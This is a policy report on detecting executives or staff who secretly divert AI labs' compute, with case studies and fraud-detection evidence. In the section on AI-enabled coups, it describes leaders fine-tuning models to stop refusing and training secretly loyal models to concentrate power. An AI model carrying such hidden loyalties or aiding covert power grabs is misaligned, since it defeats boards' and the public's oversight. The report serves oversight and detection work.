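# Detecting insider diversion of compute inside frontier AI projects

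## What diverting a lab's compute means, and why executives are hard to catch

Insider diversion of compute occurs when people inside an AI lab use its computing power for a purpose they hide from those entitled to know, such as the board of directors. Compute here means both the processing power that trains and runs AI models and the use of that power over time. This report concerns frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. An engineer might divert a little compute to mine cryptocurrency, as employees elsewhere have done. A harder case is a chief executive or other senior leader who diverts enough to train a model, or to run thousands of AI agents, without the board or most of the staff knowing.

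### Chips, jobs and models

An accelerator is a specialised chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the arithmetic of AI models. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, can do about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second. A cluster is a large number of accelerators joined by fast network links so that thousands can work on one problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably had more than a million.

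Researchers normally get chips by submitting a job, which is a program together with a request for, say, 500 accelerators for two days. Software called the scheduler finds free chips, starts the job and records who ran it. Labs measure usage in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour.

Most of these jobs are training, fine-tuning or inference. Training creates a model by feeding it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks to change its behaviour. It can add a skill or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Every chatbot reply requires inference, and so does every step an AI agent takes. An agent is a model that works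 through a long task using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

### Who decides what is authorised

Misuse by an ordinary employee is easy to define. The lab gives an engineer a quota of chip-hours for certain work, and anything else the engineer runs is unauthorised. This definition fails for senior executives because they set the quotas. A chief executive who tells two trusted engineers to reserve a thousand accelerators for a confidential project has, on the face of it, authorised the project. The job runs under valid accounts with a manager's approval, so software that searches for unauthorised use will not flag it.

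Compute use is diversion when the people entitled to know its purpose do not know it. Labs have good reasons to keep some projects confidential, such as protecting trade secrets and dangerous model capabilities. A project that the board has approved is therefore not diversion, even if nine tenths of the staff have never heard of it. Diversion can also happen in plain view, as when a job that appears in every log as "evaluation" is really training a private model.

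Detection therefore needs two things that ordinary computer security does not supply. The first is an approved compute budget, fixed in advance, that states which projects may use how many chip-hours and for what purpose. The second is a person or body with the right to compare actual use with that budget, and whose position does not depend on the executive concerned. Without them, even a perfect record of every job would not show whether compute had been diverted.

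The budget has to be fairly detailed, too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs behind released models. The rest went on work such as scaling experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. If the budget had a single line for "research", a hidden run could be included in that other 90% without breaching the budget.

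Executives can also override controls that bind everyone else. Depending on how the lab divides duties, an executive may be able to exempt an account from logging, shorten how long the lab keeps records, or choose who reviews them. An executive may therefore be able to change the controls before hiding a job, and give a respectable reason for doing so, while an engineer has to get past the controls already in place.

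### Three forms of diversion

In form (a), redirected chips, accelerators that the lab has paid for never reach its cluster. Somebody sends a shipment to another building, or assigns rented capacity to an account that the lab's own engineers cannot see. OpenAI, for example, relies on capacity from other companies, in 2026 principally Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The same source shows OpenAI's total capacity growing from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. During growth that fast, a small shortfall is easy to explain as a late delivery. The lab's scheduler has no record of the missing chips because it never controlled them.

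Form (b) is a hidden training or fine-tuning run. A job on the lab's cluster builds or alters a model that the board does not know about, and the job has either a false description or no record at all.

Form (c) is hidden inference. Someone secretly uses the lab's existing models for private ends, for example as a workforce of AI agents that takes instructions from one person. This need not produce a new model, so there may be no new parameter file to find. Outside oversight of such use has been thin. An August article in Fortune (2026) on Washington's plans for reviewing new models noted that critics had faulted many earlier governance proposals for overlooking companies' own use of unreleased models.

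The forms can also follow one another. A leader might fine-tune a copy of the lab's best model to stop it from refusing certain requests, which is form (b) and may take little time, and then run the copy for months, which is form (c).

### What 1% of a cluster can train

Take a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. One per cent of it is 1,000 chips. Suppose that each can do 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and achieves 40% of that in practice, since chips in a large job spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

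1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The run takes up 2.16 million chip-hours.

To see what that much compute could train, one can estimate the training compute of a published model with a standard rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the rule counts only the active parameters.

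The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V4-Flash model, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 32 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). That works out to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the hidden run could cover all of this stage of training with some compute left over. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash at maximum reasoning effort performed about as well on reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published that September, describes a newer model with up to 16 billion active parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens. The 1,000 chips would need about 125 days for the same stage of its training. DeepSeek found this model on par with closed frontier models on standard tests of agent work, but behind the largest ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

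| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | about 800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | about 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | about 3,100 |

These figures are rough because the rule leaves out later fine-tuning, some of the computation needed to handle long texts, and all the experiments before a successful run. Experiments are normally the larger expense, but an insider avoids most of that expense. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. A lab's own leaders already know what works and have the training data on their servers.

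A hidden run on 1,000 chips, or 1% of the cluster, yields a capable model but not the strongest in the world. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Matching it in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips, too many to dismiss as a rounding error. A leader who wanted the strongest model would do better to copy the lab's own and fine-tune the copy.

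The example is also conservative about the size of labs. A thousand chips are about 0.06% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The hidden run would cost $4.3 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The run would be less than 0.01% of that, too little for anyone to notice by looking at annual totals.

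### What a few days of inference can do

A hidden training run has to last for weeks, but hidden inference can be over in days. An authorised OpenAI project in September 2026 gives an idea of how much can be done in that time. After hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, the company set a new internal model to work on the rest. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 concurrent agents settled whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, reaching a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that the model was not available to the public.

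If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would have been 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. The comparison is crude, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, and because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem as the effort went on. But it shows roughly how large a workforce a few people can start up in a week.

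OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At the same assumed $2 per chip-hour, each million dollars would keep about 5,700 chips busy for 88 hours, so a $4 million effort would occupy around 23,000. It would cost about as much as the hidden training run above, but the use would be concentrated in a few days instead of spread thinly over a long period. Someone watching the cluster that week could hardly miss it, but a board that compared use with budget once a quarter might not learn of it until three months later.

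Smaller bursts are harder to detect, even while they are happening. During the same project, nearly 100 agents resolved a related open question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. This took about 5,000 agent-hours, well under 1% of the larger effort, and would be very hard to distinguish from a lab's ordinary traffic.

This was not diversion, because OpenAI ran the project openly within the company. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout. But someone could have used the same chips and model for those 88 hours to develop a political strategy or search for weaknesses in another organisation's computers.

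### The case for worrying about leaders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument that lab leaders might do such a thing. It was published in April by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. It starts by observing that people who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse or reveal the plan. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that someone trying to take over a government today has to hold together a broad coalition, and its members' scruples limit what that person can do. Sufficiently capable AI workers could replace the coalition.

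Forethought expects labs to restrict even their own employees' access to models as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption from these restrictions and from monitoring, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Senior figures also influence how the lab allocates compute and may be able to direct more of it to their own projects. Once AI systems do most of the research, a small group could develop stronger models without involving other colleagues who might notice.

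Secret access of this kind, form (c), would give its holders superior help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The argument also involves form (b), since leaders could train models to be secretly loyal to them, have those models build the next generation with the same loyalty, and wait until governments and armies had adopted the results. The fine-tuning this requires could easily pass as ordinary work, because technical staff fine-tune models all the time for their research.

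The remedy most relevant to compute is transparency about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. For high-stakes uses such as AI research, Forethought wants labs to publish redacted versions of this information and share the full version with trusted recipients, including government officials, legislators from all major parties, expert bodies, and a significant number of the lab's own employees. Independent auditors would need enough access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate. Uses that take a great deal of compute would require sign-off from more people. Forethought is in effect asking for the baseline and the entitled reader described earlier, but with several readers, so that an executive could not defeat the arrangement by winning over one of them.

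Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. But they argue that the leader could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that reducing transparency would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. They also think that many potential wrongdoers are opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not dismantle a working system of checks to create one. This is a guess about character, and they offer little evidence for it. Their argument about removing transparency is stronger, because the people who receive an established compute report would notice if an executive cancelled it.

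There are good reasons to doubt the larger threat. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from a careers advice organisation, treats the threat as serious but also explains why power might stay distributed. AI might never become good enough at persuasion or AI research to give one group a decisive lead. People trying to seize power might not trust their own AI systems, which could turn on them. Existing institutions might also respond, since voters, the press and most people in power stand to lose.

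The doubt about capability has weakened since Forethought made its argument, which depended on AI far beyond anything then available. A system that can settle a Millennium Prize Problem in four days is much closer to what the argument assumes, though skill at mathematics does not imply skill at politics. 80,000 Hours attaches a condition to the claim about institutions, saying that people will defend their power "if they are able to tell what's going on". Relying on institutions therefore means relying on someone to detect the diversion soon enough for a response to matter. Hadshar has since doubted that institutions would be quick enough. In remarks that Qureshi quotes, she observes that existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and asks what happens to them when vast AI workforces can act much faster.

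Another objection is that countermeasures could backfire. Closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so. This risk is a reason to choose carefully who receives a lab's compute records, and to favour sending them to several bodies that do not answer to one another.

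## Past cases of insiders misusing computing resources

Public research institutions in the United States, Russia and Australia have caught insiders mining cryptocurrency on their supercomputers. Miners around the world race their computers to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Mining suits a dishonest insider because it takes little more than a program and electricity that the institution pays for.

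ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging its model training, and Elon Musk had Nvidia send chips meant for Tesla to another of his companies. The Tesla case is the closest of these to diversion by an executive, though people still dispute whether Musk did anything wrong.

### Cryptocurrency mining on research supercomputers

The American case appears in a March 2014 report to Congress by NSF OIG, the inspector general's office at the US National Science Foundation. A researcher used more than $150,000 worth of foundation-supported supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been running tests, but neither university had authorised any. Both universities noted that the researcher had logged in remotely and might have tried to hide the activity, in one case by going through a mirror site in Europe.

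The researcher lost access to all the supercomputers that the foundation funds. The foundation also imposed a government-wide suspension, which cuts a person off from federal grants and contracts. The inspector general's office wrote only that it had "received reports" of the abuse, so it is unclear who first noticed the mining, or how. The price of bitcoin later rose so much that an auction of the coins returned almost $820,000 to the foundation, according to a later edition of NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. That was more than five times the stated value of the computer time.

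The Russian case took place at a nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, a closed city about 400 kilometres from Moscow. The institute keeps its supercomputers on a network isolated from the internet, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. Three employees mined cryptocurrency there between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on idle computers. Court materials put the damage at $17,700, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). A court sentenced Andrei Rybkin to three years and three months in a penal colony for illegally accessing computer information, breaking the rules for operating computers and spreading a harmful virus. Andrei Shatokhin received a suspended sentence of four years. Denis Baykov was fined 450,000 roubles, or about $7,000, according to The Moscow Times'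 *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019).

The men seem to have been caught because the network was isolated. A mining program needs an outside connection to receive the current puzzle and submit its answers. *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for 'Bitcoin Mining Plot'*, from the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, summarises Russian media reports that link the discovery to an attempt to connect the supercomputer to the internet, which alerted the centre's security department. The institute also spoke of "an attempt" at unauthorised use, but the court materials describe about five months of mining. Either the security staff took months to notice the connection, or the men had been mining some other way before the attempt that exposed them.

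CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, caught its miner sooner. In January 2018 it hired Jonathan Khoo as a contractor for data archiving and software support, which gave him access to its servers and supercomputers. He altered data on those systems to make them mine the cryptocurrencies Ethereum and Monero. CSIRO detected a "serious impairment" of its infrastructure and went to the police, who searched Khoo's home that March. In *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers*, the Australian Federal Police (2020) estimated that he had mined about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency and cost CSIRO at least A$76,000. The magazine Information Age dates his work at CSIRO to January and February 2018, so the mining cannot have lasted much more than two months.

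The court case took far longer. Police charged Khoo in May 2019, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*. He pleaded guilty in February 2020, and that September a court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, including 300 hours of community service.

CSIRO probably noticed the mining so quickly partly because it interfered with other work. The police said that it had taken capacity from pulsar research, medical research and climate modelling. The miners at Sarov used idle computers at night and lasted more than twice as long. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that an AI lab that investigates only when researchers complain of slow jobs would miss diversion of idle chips.

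The American researcher made at most 7 cents in bitcoin for each dollar of computer time, and Khoo made about 12 cents. Mining was still worth doing for them because someone else paid for the computer time. An executive who secretly trains a model doesn't pay for the compute either, and may value the result far above its cost. The 90-day training run described earlier would use about $4.3 million of compute, nearly 30 times as much as the American researcher took.

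A hidden training run would also avoid the signs that exposed some of the miners. It would not need an internet connection if the training data were already on the lab's servers. It would not look out of place on an AI lab's cluster, whereas mining software does on a scientific supercomputer. If an executive had reserved the chips in advance, other researchers would see fewer available chips rather than a sudden fault in their own work.

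### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024, before his alleged misconduct became public. It alleges that Tian tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but did not affect official projects or other business.

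ByteDance confirmed the dismissal only in October, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media. It said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* notes that the company rejected rumours that the damage ran to millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs. It still sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) remarked that Chinese companies often sue employees but seldom sue interns or seek so much money. The court had not heard the case by the end of November 2024, and these details come from ByteDance's side of the dispute.

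ByteDance accuses Tian of sabotage, not of diverting chips to a project of his own. But a junior employee who could interfere with training for up to two months had considerable power over the company's compute, and an executive could have far more. It is unclear how ByteDance traced the tampering. If nobody had posted about it, the public might have learned of it only from the lawsuit, or not at all.

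### Nvidia chips redirected from Tesla to X and xAI

In 2023 Musk ran Tesla, a publicly traded carmaker, and controlled private companies including the social media company X and the AI developer xAI. All three wanted Nvidia's H100 chips, which were scarce. That December, an Nvidia employee wrote in an internal memo that Musk was giving X priority over Tesla by "redirecting 12K of shipped H100 GPUs originally slated for Tesla". In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had on order for January and June.

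CNBC obtained the memo and reported on it on 4 June 2024, according to Reuters' *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X* (2024). The trade publication Automotive Dive, citing CNBC, put the value of the redirected shipment at $500 million. CNBC had also seen a February 2024 Nvidia email describing a "Musk mandate" to make 100,000 chips available to xAI by the end of that year, according to a copy of CNBC's report republished by Newsio (2024).

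Musk acknowledged the redirection the same month, saying that Tesla had no place to send the chips (Fortune, September 2024). In July he told investment analysts that xAI had been "helpful in advancing Full Self-Driving", Tesla's driving software, and in building Tesla's new data centre. He also planned to discuss with Tesla's board a possible $5 billion investment in xAI.

Tesla was due to receive the same number of chips later, so it stood to lose computing time. If all 12,000 chips arrived one month late, Tesla would lose about 8.8 million chip-hours, four times the total for the hidden 90-day training run. A six-month delay would lose it about 53 million. But if Musk was right that Tesla could not have installed the chips, the loss was close to zero, because they would have sat unused in a warehouse.

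Much therefore depends on how much spare space and power Tesla's data centres had that winter. Musk told investors on 23 April 2024 that Tesla would go from 35,000 H100s to 85,000 by the end of the year. Tesla evidently had room for many chips by April, but this does not show that it had room for another 12,000 the previous December. Its construction and power records would be better evidence than any statement by Musk or his critics.

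Whether this was diversion also depends on whether Tesla's directors knew. Automotive Dive pointed out that Musk did not mention the redirection when he discussed Tesla's H100 supply on the April call. That is weak evidence of concealment, since the directors could have known something that investors did not. Musk did not hide the transfer from Nvidia, whose staff recorded his name and the number of chips.

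The stronger complaint is about Musk's conflict of interest. He was on both sides of the exchange and had reasons to favour the private companies over Tesla's other shareholders. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Tesla's board in August 2024, raising concerns about Musk's "misappropriation of company resources" and the board's failure to hold him accountable (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024).

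This episode resembles form (a), redirected chips, whether or not it was improper. Tesla's job records could not have revealed it. Tesla's purchasing staff might have noticed a missing delivery, but they might also have accepted an explanation from the chief executive. Nvidia had a clear record because it needed to know where to send the chips. Even so, almost six months passed between the memo and CNBC's report.

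### The shareholder lawsuits

Nine days after CNBC's report, a Cleveland pension fund and two individual shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. It was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf, often because they are accusing its leaders. They claimed Musk had breached his duties to Tesla by founding and running xAI, hiring Tesla employees for it, using Tesla's data to develop xAI's products, and diverting chips to X and xAI. They also accused the directors of failing to oversee him. Other shareholders had filed two suits in the preceding three weeks, mainly over Musk's sales of Tesla stock. One of those suits also concerned his work on xAI.

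Later on the day the Cleveland fund sued, holders of 63% of Tesla's shares voted to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. They also approved a bylaw that requires shareholders to bring derivative suits in Texas. Tesla had announced both proposals in April, before CNBC's report, so the bylaw was not a response to it.

It still decided the Delaware cases. Lawyers for Musk and Tesla had accused the judge then in charge, Kathaleen McCormick, of bias. McCormick reassigned the litigation by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*. The new judge, Bonnie David, dismissed all three suits on 13 April 2026. Her opinion, Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), concerns where the shareholders may sue and does not rule on whether Musk had wronged Tesla.

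The choice of state matters because Texas lets companies restrict derivative suits (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*, 2026). On 13 May the investors asked Delaware's highest court to revive the cases (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026). Nearly two years after the Nvidia memo became public, the Delaware courts had not examined whether the transfer was improper.

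Outsiders could learn from the memo how many chips had moved and where they had gone, but not whether the exchange was in Tesla's interest or whether the board had agreed to it. They could have learned much of this from a board decision made before the transfer that gave the terms of the exchange and the reasons for it. Boards at AI labs could require such a decision whenever an executive wants to move compute to a company they have a personal stake in.

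### How the cases came to light

In none of these cases did executives of an AI lab secretly train a model. The Tesla case involved a chief executive and enough chips to train a large model, but X and xAI were well-known companies, and Musk admitted the transfer after CNBC reported it.

| Case | Who was involved | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining at two US universities (reported 2014) | A researcher | Unknown | Reports to the inspector general |
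| Mining at Sarov (2017) | Three employees | About five months | An attempt to connect an isolated supercomputer to the internet, according to press reports |
| Mining at CSIRO (2018) | An IT contractor | Two months or so | Impaired computer systems |
| Alleged sabotage at ByteDance (2024) | An intern | Up to two months | Unclear inside the company; social media posts made it public |
| Chips redirected from Tesla (2023, disputed) | The chief executive | Tesla was to be repaid with deliveries due in January and June | Internal Nvidia documents that CNBC obtained |

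The table leaves out cases that nobody discovered and cases that employers dealt with quietly, so it provides very little evidence of how often insiders get away with misusing compute. Five known cases would imply about five unknown ones if half of all cases became known, but about 95 if only one in twenty did.

The missing cases also bias the evidence about which methods work. Clumsy schemes that slow down other people's jobs or trip a network alarm are more likely to appear in a table like this than careful ones. The bias is probably worst for executives, who may be able to stop an internal investigation or choose who runs it. The one executive in the table came to public attention through documents from another company.

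## How workplace fraud is discovered

Five cases are too few to show which methods of detection work. There is far more evidence on occupational fraud, in which people deliberately misuse their employer's resources or assets for personal gain. Examples include padding an expense claim, taking a bribe from a supplier and falsifying a company's accounts. People who divert compute, like those who commit these offences, usually have permission to use the system involved.

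### How known frauds came to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has published studies of fraud cases since 1996. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), it surveyed certified examiners online, asking each to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable, from 143 countries and territories. It accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leans towards large frauds and excludes unsolved ones.

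The table shows how each fraud was first discovered and how long the typical fraud had been running by then. Account reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement.

| First sign of the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
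| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | Not given |

Tips exposed nearly three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. ACFE also gives the median loss for each detection method, but its two sets of loss figures disagree, so the durations are safer to rely on. For example, one chart gives $890,000 for frauds that came to light when law enforcement contacted the organization, and another gives $500,000.

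Even the median durations can mislead, because each covers only the frauds that one method caught. The median is 7 months for automated monitoring and 12 for tips, but monitoring is not necessarily faster. If software misses a fraud in its first year and a colleague reports it in the second, the case counts as a slow detection by tip and does not affect the software's median. Some frauds may also be both easy for software to recognise and likely to be discovered quickly without it.

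Each method's share also depends on how many employers use it, so the shares are not detection probabilities. Limited use explains only part of automated monitoring's low share, though. About 49% of the organisations monitored their data proactively, and even if all the automated detections took place at those organisations, they would make up only about 6% of the known frauds there.

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), an older study of the financial sector, also found that software played a small part in detecting fraud. It analysed 80 fraud cases from US Secret Service files, 67 of them committed by insiders. Audits exposed 41% of the frauds. The person who discovered the fraud was an employee in 54% of cases and a customer in 30%. Software was known to have helped detect only 6%. Even after investigators knew something was wrong, they were known to have used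 transaction, database or access logs in only 20% of cases.

The culprits left little for software to detect, because in 57 of the 80 cases they used access that their employer had granted them or got round a procedure by non-technical means. One accountant used the normal functions of a payroll system to add an imaginary employee to a client's payroll, and collected the wages for six years. An executive who reserves accelerators for a falsely described project would likewise use the scheduler in the normal way.

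### Fraud by executives and managers

Senior people commit fewer of the known frauds, but theirs last longer and cost more. ACFE found that employers also punish senior offenders less often than lower-ranking ones.

| Rank | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | Unpunished by the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Managers | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
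| Owners and executives | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

The median loss was 9.5 times as large for executives as for employees. Executives went undetected for nearly three times as long and took money more than three times as fast, at $20,700 a month compared with $6,300 for employees. Faster detection would therefore remove only part of the gap. If employers had discovered executives' frauds after 8 months, a typical one would still have cost about $165,000.

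The top rank includes both executives and owners. This probably affects the figures on punishment, because nobody can dismiss the sole owner of a small firm. The chief executive of an AI lab normally answers to a board, though a founder who can choose the board's members may be in a position closer to an owner's.

Examiners also named the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. In cases involving executives, they blamed missing controls for 28% of the frauds, override of existing controls for 20%, and "poor tone at the top" for another 20%. They blamed override for about a fifth of the frauds at every rank, although one would expect it to be much more common among executives.

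A possible explanation is that executives can prevent a control from being created. The examiner then records a missing control, though the culprit may be the reason it is missing. For example, an executive at an AI lab who stops the board from setting a detailed compute budget would not need to override one later.

Cummings and colleagues found a similar gap between ranks. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for non-managers. Managers could change business processes, sometimes by manipulating the people under them, while the typical non-manager was a customer service worker who altered accounts or stole customers' details. Accountants, whom the study counted as non-managers, evaded detection for 41 months. They had little authority over other people but much control over the records. The researchers warn against generalising from their cases, nearly all of which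 ended in a conviction. However, AI labs also have senior staff and staff who control the records.

Chief executives appear far more often in studies of false accounts. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) examined 347 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, accused of accounting fraud in cases published from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%. According to the Journal of Accountancy (1999), the chief executive was also named in 72% of cases in the preceding study, which covered 1987 to 1997.

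These are allegations, and most concern the years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. They still help to interpret the 16% in the survey of examiners. Staff at any level can pad an expense claim, but falsifying a company's accounts generally takes authority over its finances. Secretly using thousands of accelerators would likewise take authority over compute, so for large diversions the executives' median of 23 months is a better starting point for estimating how long they would last than the overall median of 12. The accounting frauds in the SEC cases lasted about as long, with a median of 24 months.

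Beasley and colleagues also compared the companies with similar ones that had no known fraud. The boards differed in few respects, and some of the differences were the opposite of what one might expect. A board that looks independent on paper may not be much of a safeguard. Changes of auditor were more revealing. Between their last honest accounts and their last false ones, 26% of the fraud companies changed auditors, compared with 12% of the others over the same period. So a lab's board might ask questions when an executive wants to replace whoever checks the compute records.

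### Controls that go with faster detection

Frauds ended sooner at organisations with certain controls. ACFE reports that the median fraud lasted 8 months where the employer carried out surprise audits and 16 months where it did not. The medians were 9 months with proactive data monitoring and 16 without it, and 8 months with job rotation or compulsory holidays and 12 without them.

A surprise audit could expose fraud because the culprit has no time to alter the records beforehand. Job rotation gives the culprit's work to someone else, who may notice a payment that makes no sense. Data monitoring can flag a supplier whose bank account matches an employee's.

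But these figures are correlations, and other differences between employers could explain them. Larger organisations used the controls more often. Among those with at least 100 employees, 52% carried out surprise audits, 58% monitored data and 32% rotated jobs, compared with 16%, 17% and 8% of smaller ones. An employer with one of these controls is likely to have several, along with more accountants and better records, and the survey data cannot separate their effects. Banks and other financial firms accounted for 439 of the cases, with a median duration of only 8 months. If they use these controls more than other employers do, part of the apparent benefit may come from other features of the industry.

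The fraudster's rank could produce the same pattern. If owners commit more of the frauds at small firms, those frauds will last longer for reasons that have little to do with surprise audits.

The survey also includes only discovered frauds. If an employer starts surprise audits and finds three old frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the audits are working, but they add three long frauds to the employer's record. This bias makes a good control look worse than it is, though differences between employers probably bias the comparison the other way. Measuring the effect properly would require introducing the control at randomly chosen organisations and comparing them with the rest.

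None of these controls applies automatically to executives. A chief executive may know when a surprise audit is coming, or may have ordered it, and companies seldom rotate their chief executives. Subordinates may be harder for an executive to control. In frauds by owners, the median loss was $500,000 at organisations that did not train employees to recognise fraud and less than half that at organisations that did. This is another correlation, but it is consistent with junior staff being able to limit what the person at the top can do.

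### Who exposes fraud in large companies

Frontier AI labs are large organisations that journalists and regulators watch closely, so evidence on big companies is especially relevant. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light.

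Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited whoever first brought a fraud to light, even if the press called someone else the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal because its reporting came first.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales attributed 34% of the fraud detections they studied to companies' own governance. They set those aside because they could not tell how many other frauds boards had stopped privately. Employees exposed 17% of the rest, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and financial analysts about 14%. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC only 7%. These percentages come from the October 2009 manuscript of their paper, which the Journal of Finance published in 2010. Their 2007 working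 paper gives somewhat different ones, including 19% for employees and 14% for auditors.

Many of the people who detected fraud had no formal duty to look for it but came across the evidence in their ordinary work. An engineer who keeps a power plant safe, or an official who inspects drug factories, sees things that a financial regulator would have to search for. At an AI lab, the engineers who maintain the cluster and the people who pay its suppliers are in a similar position.

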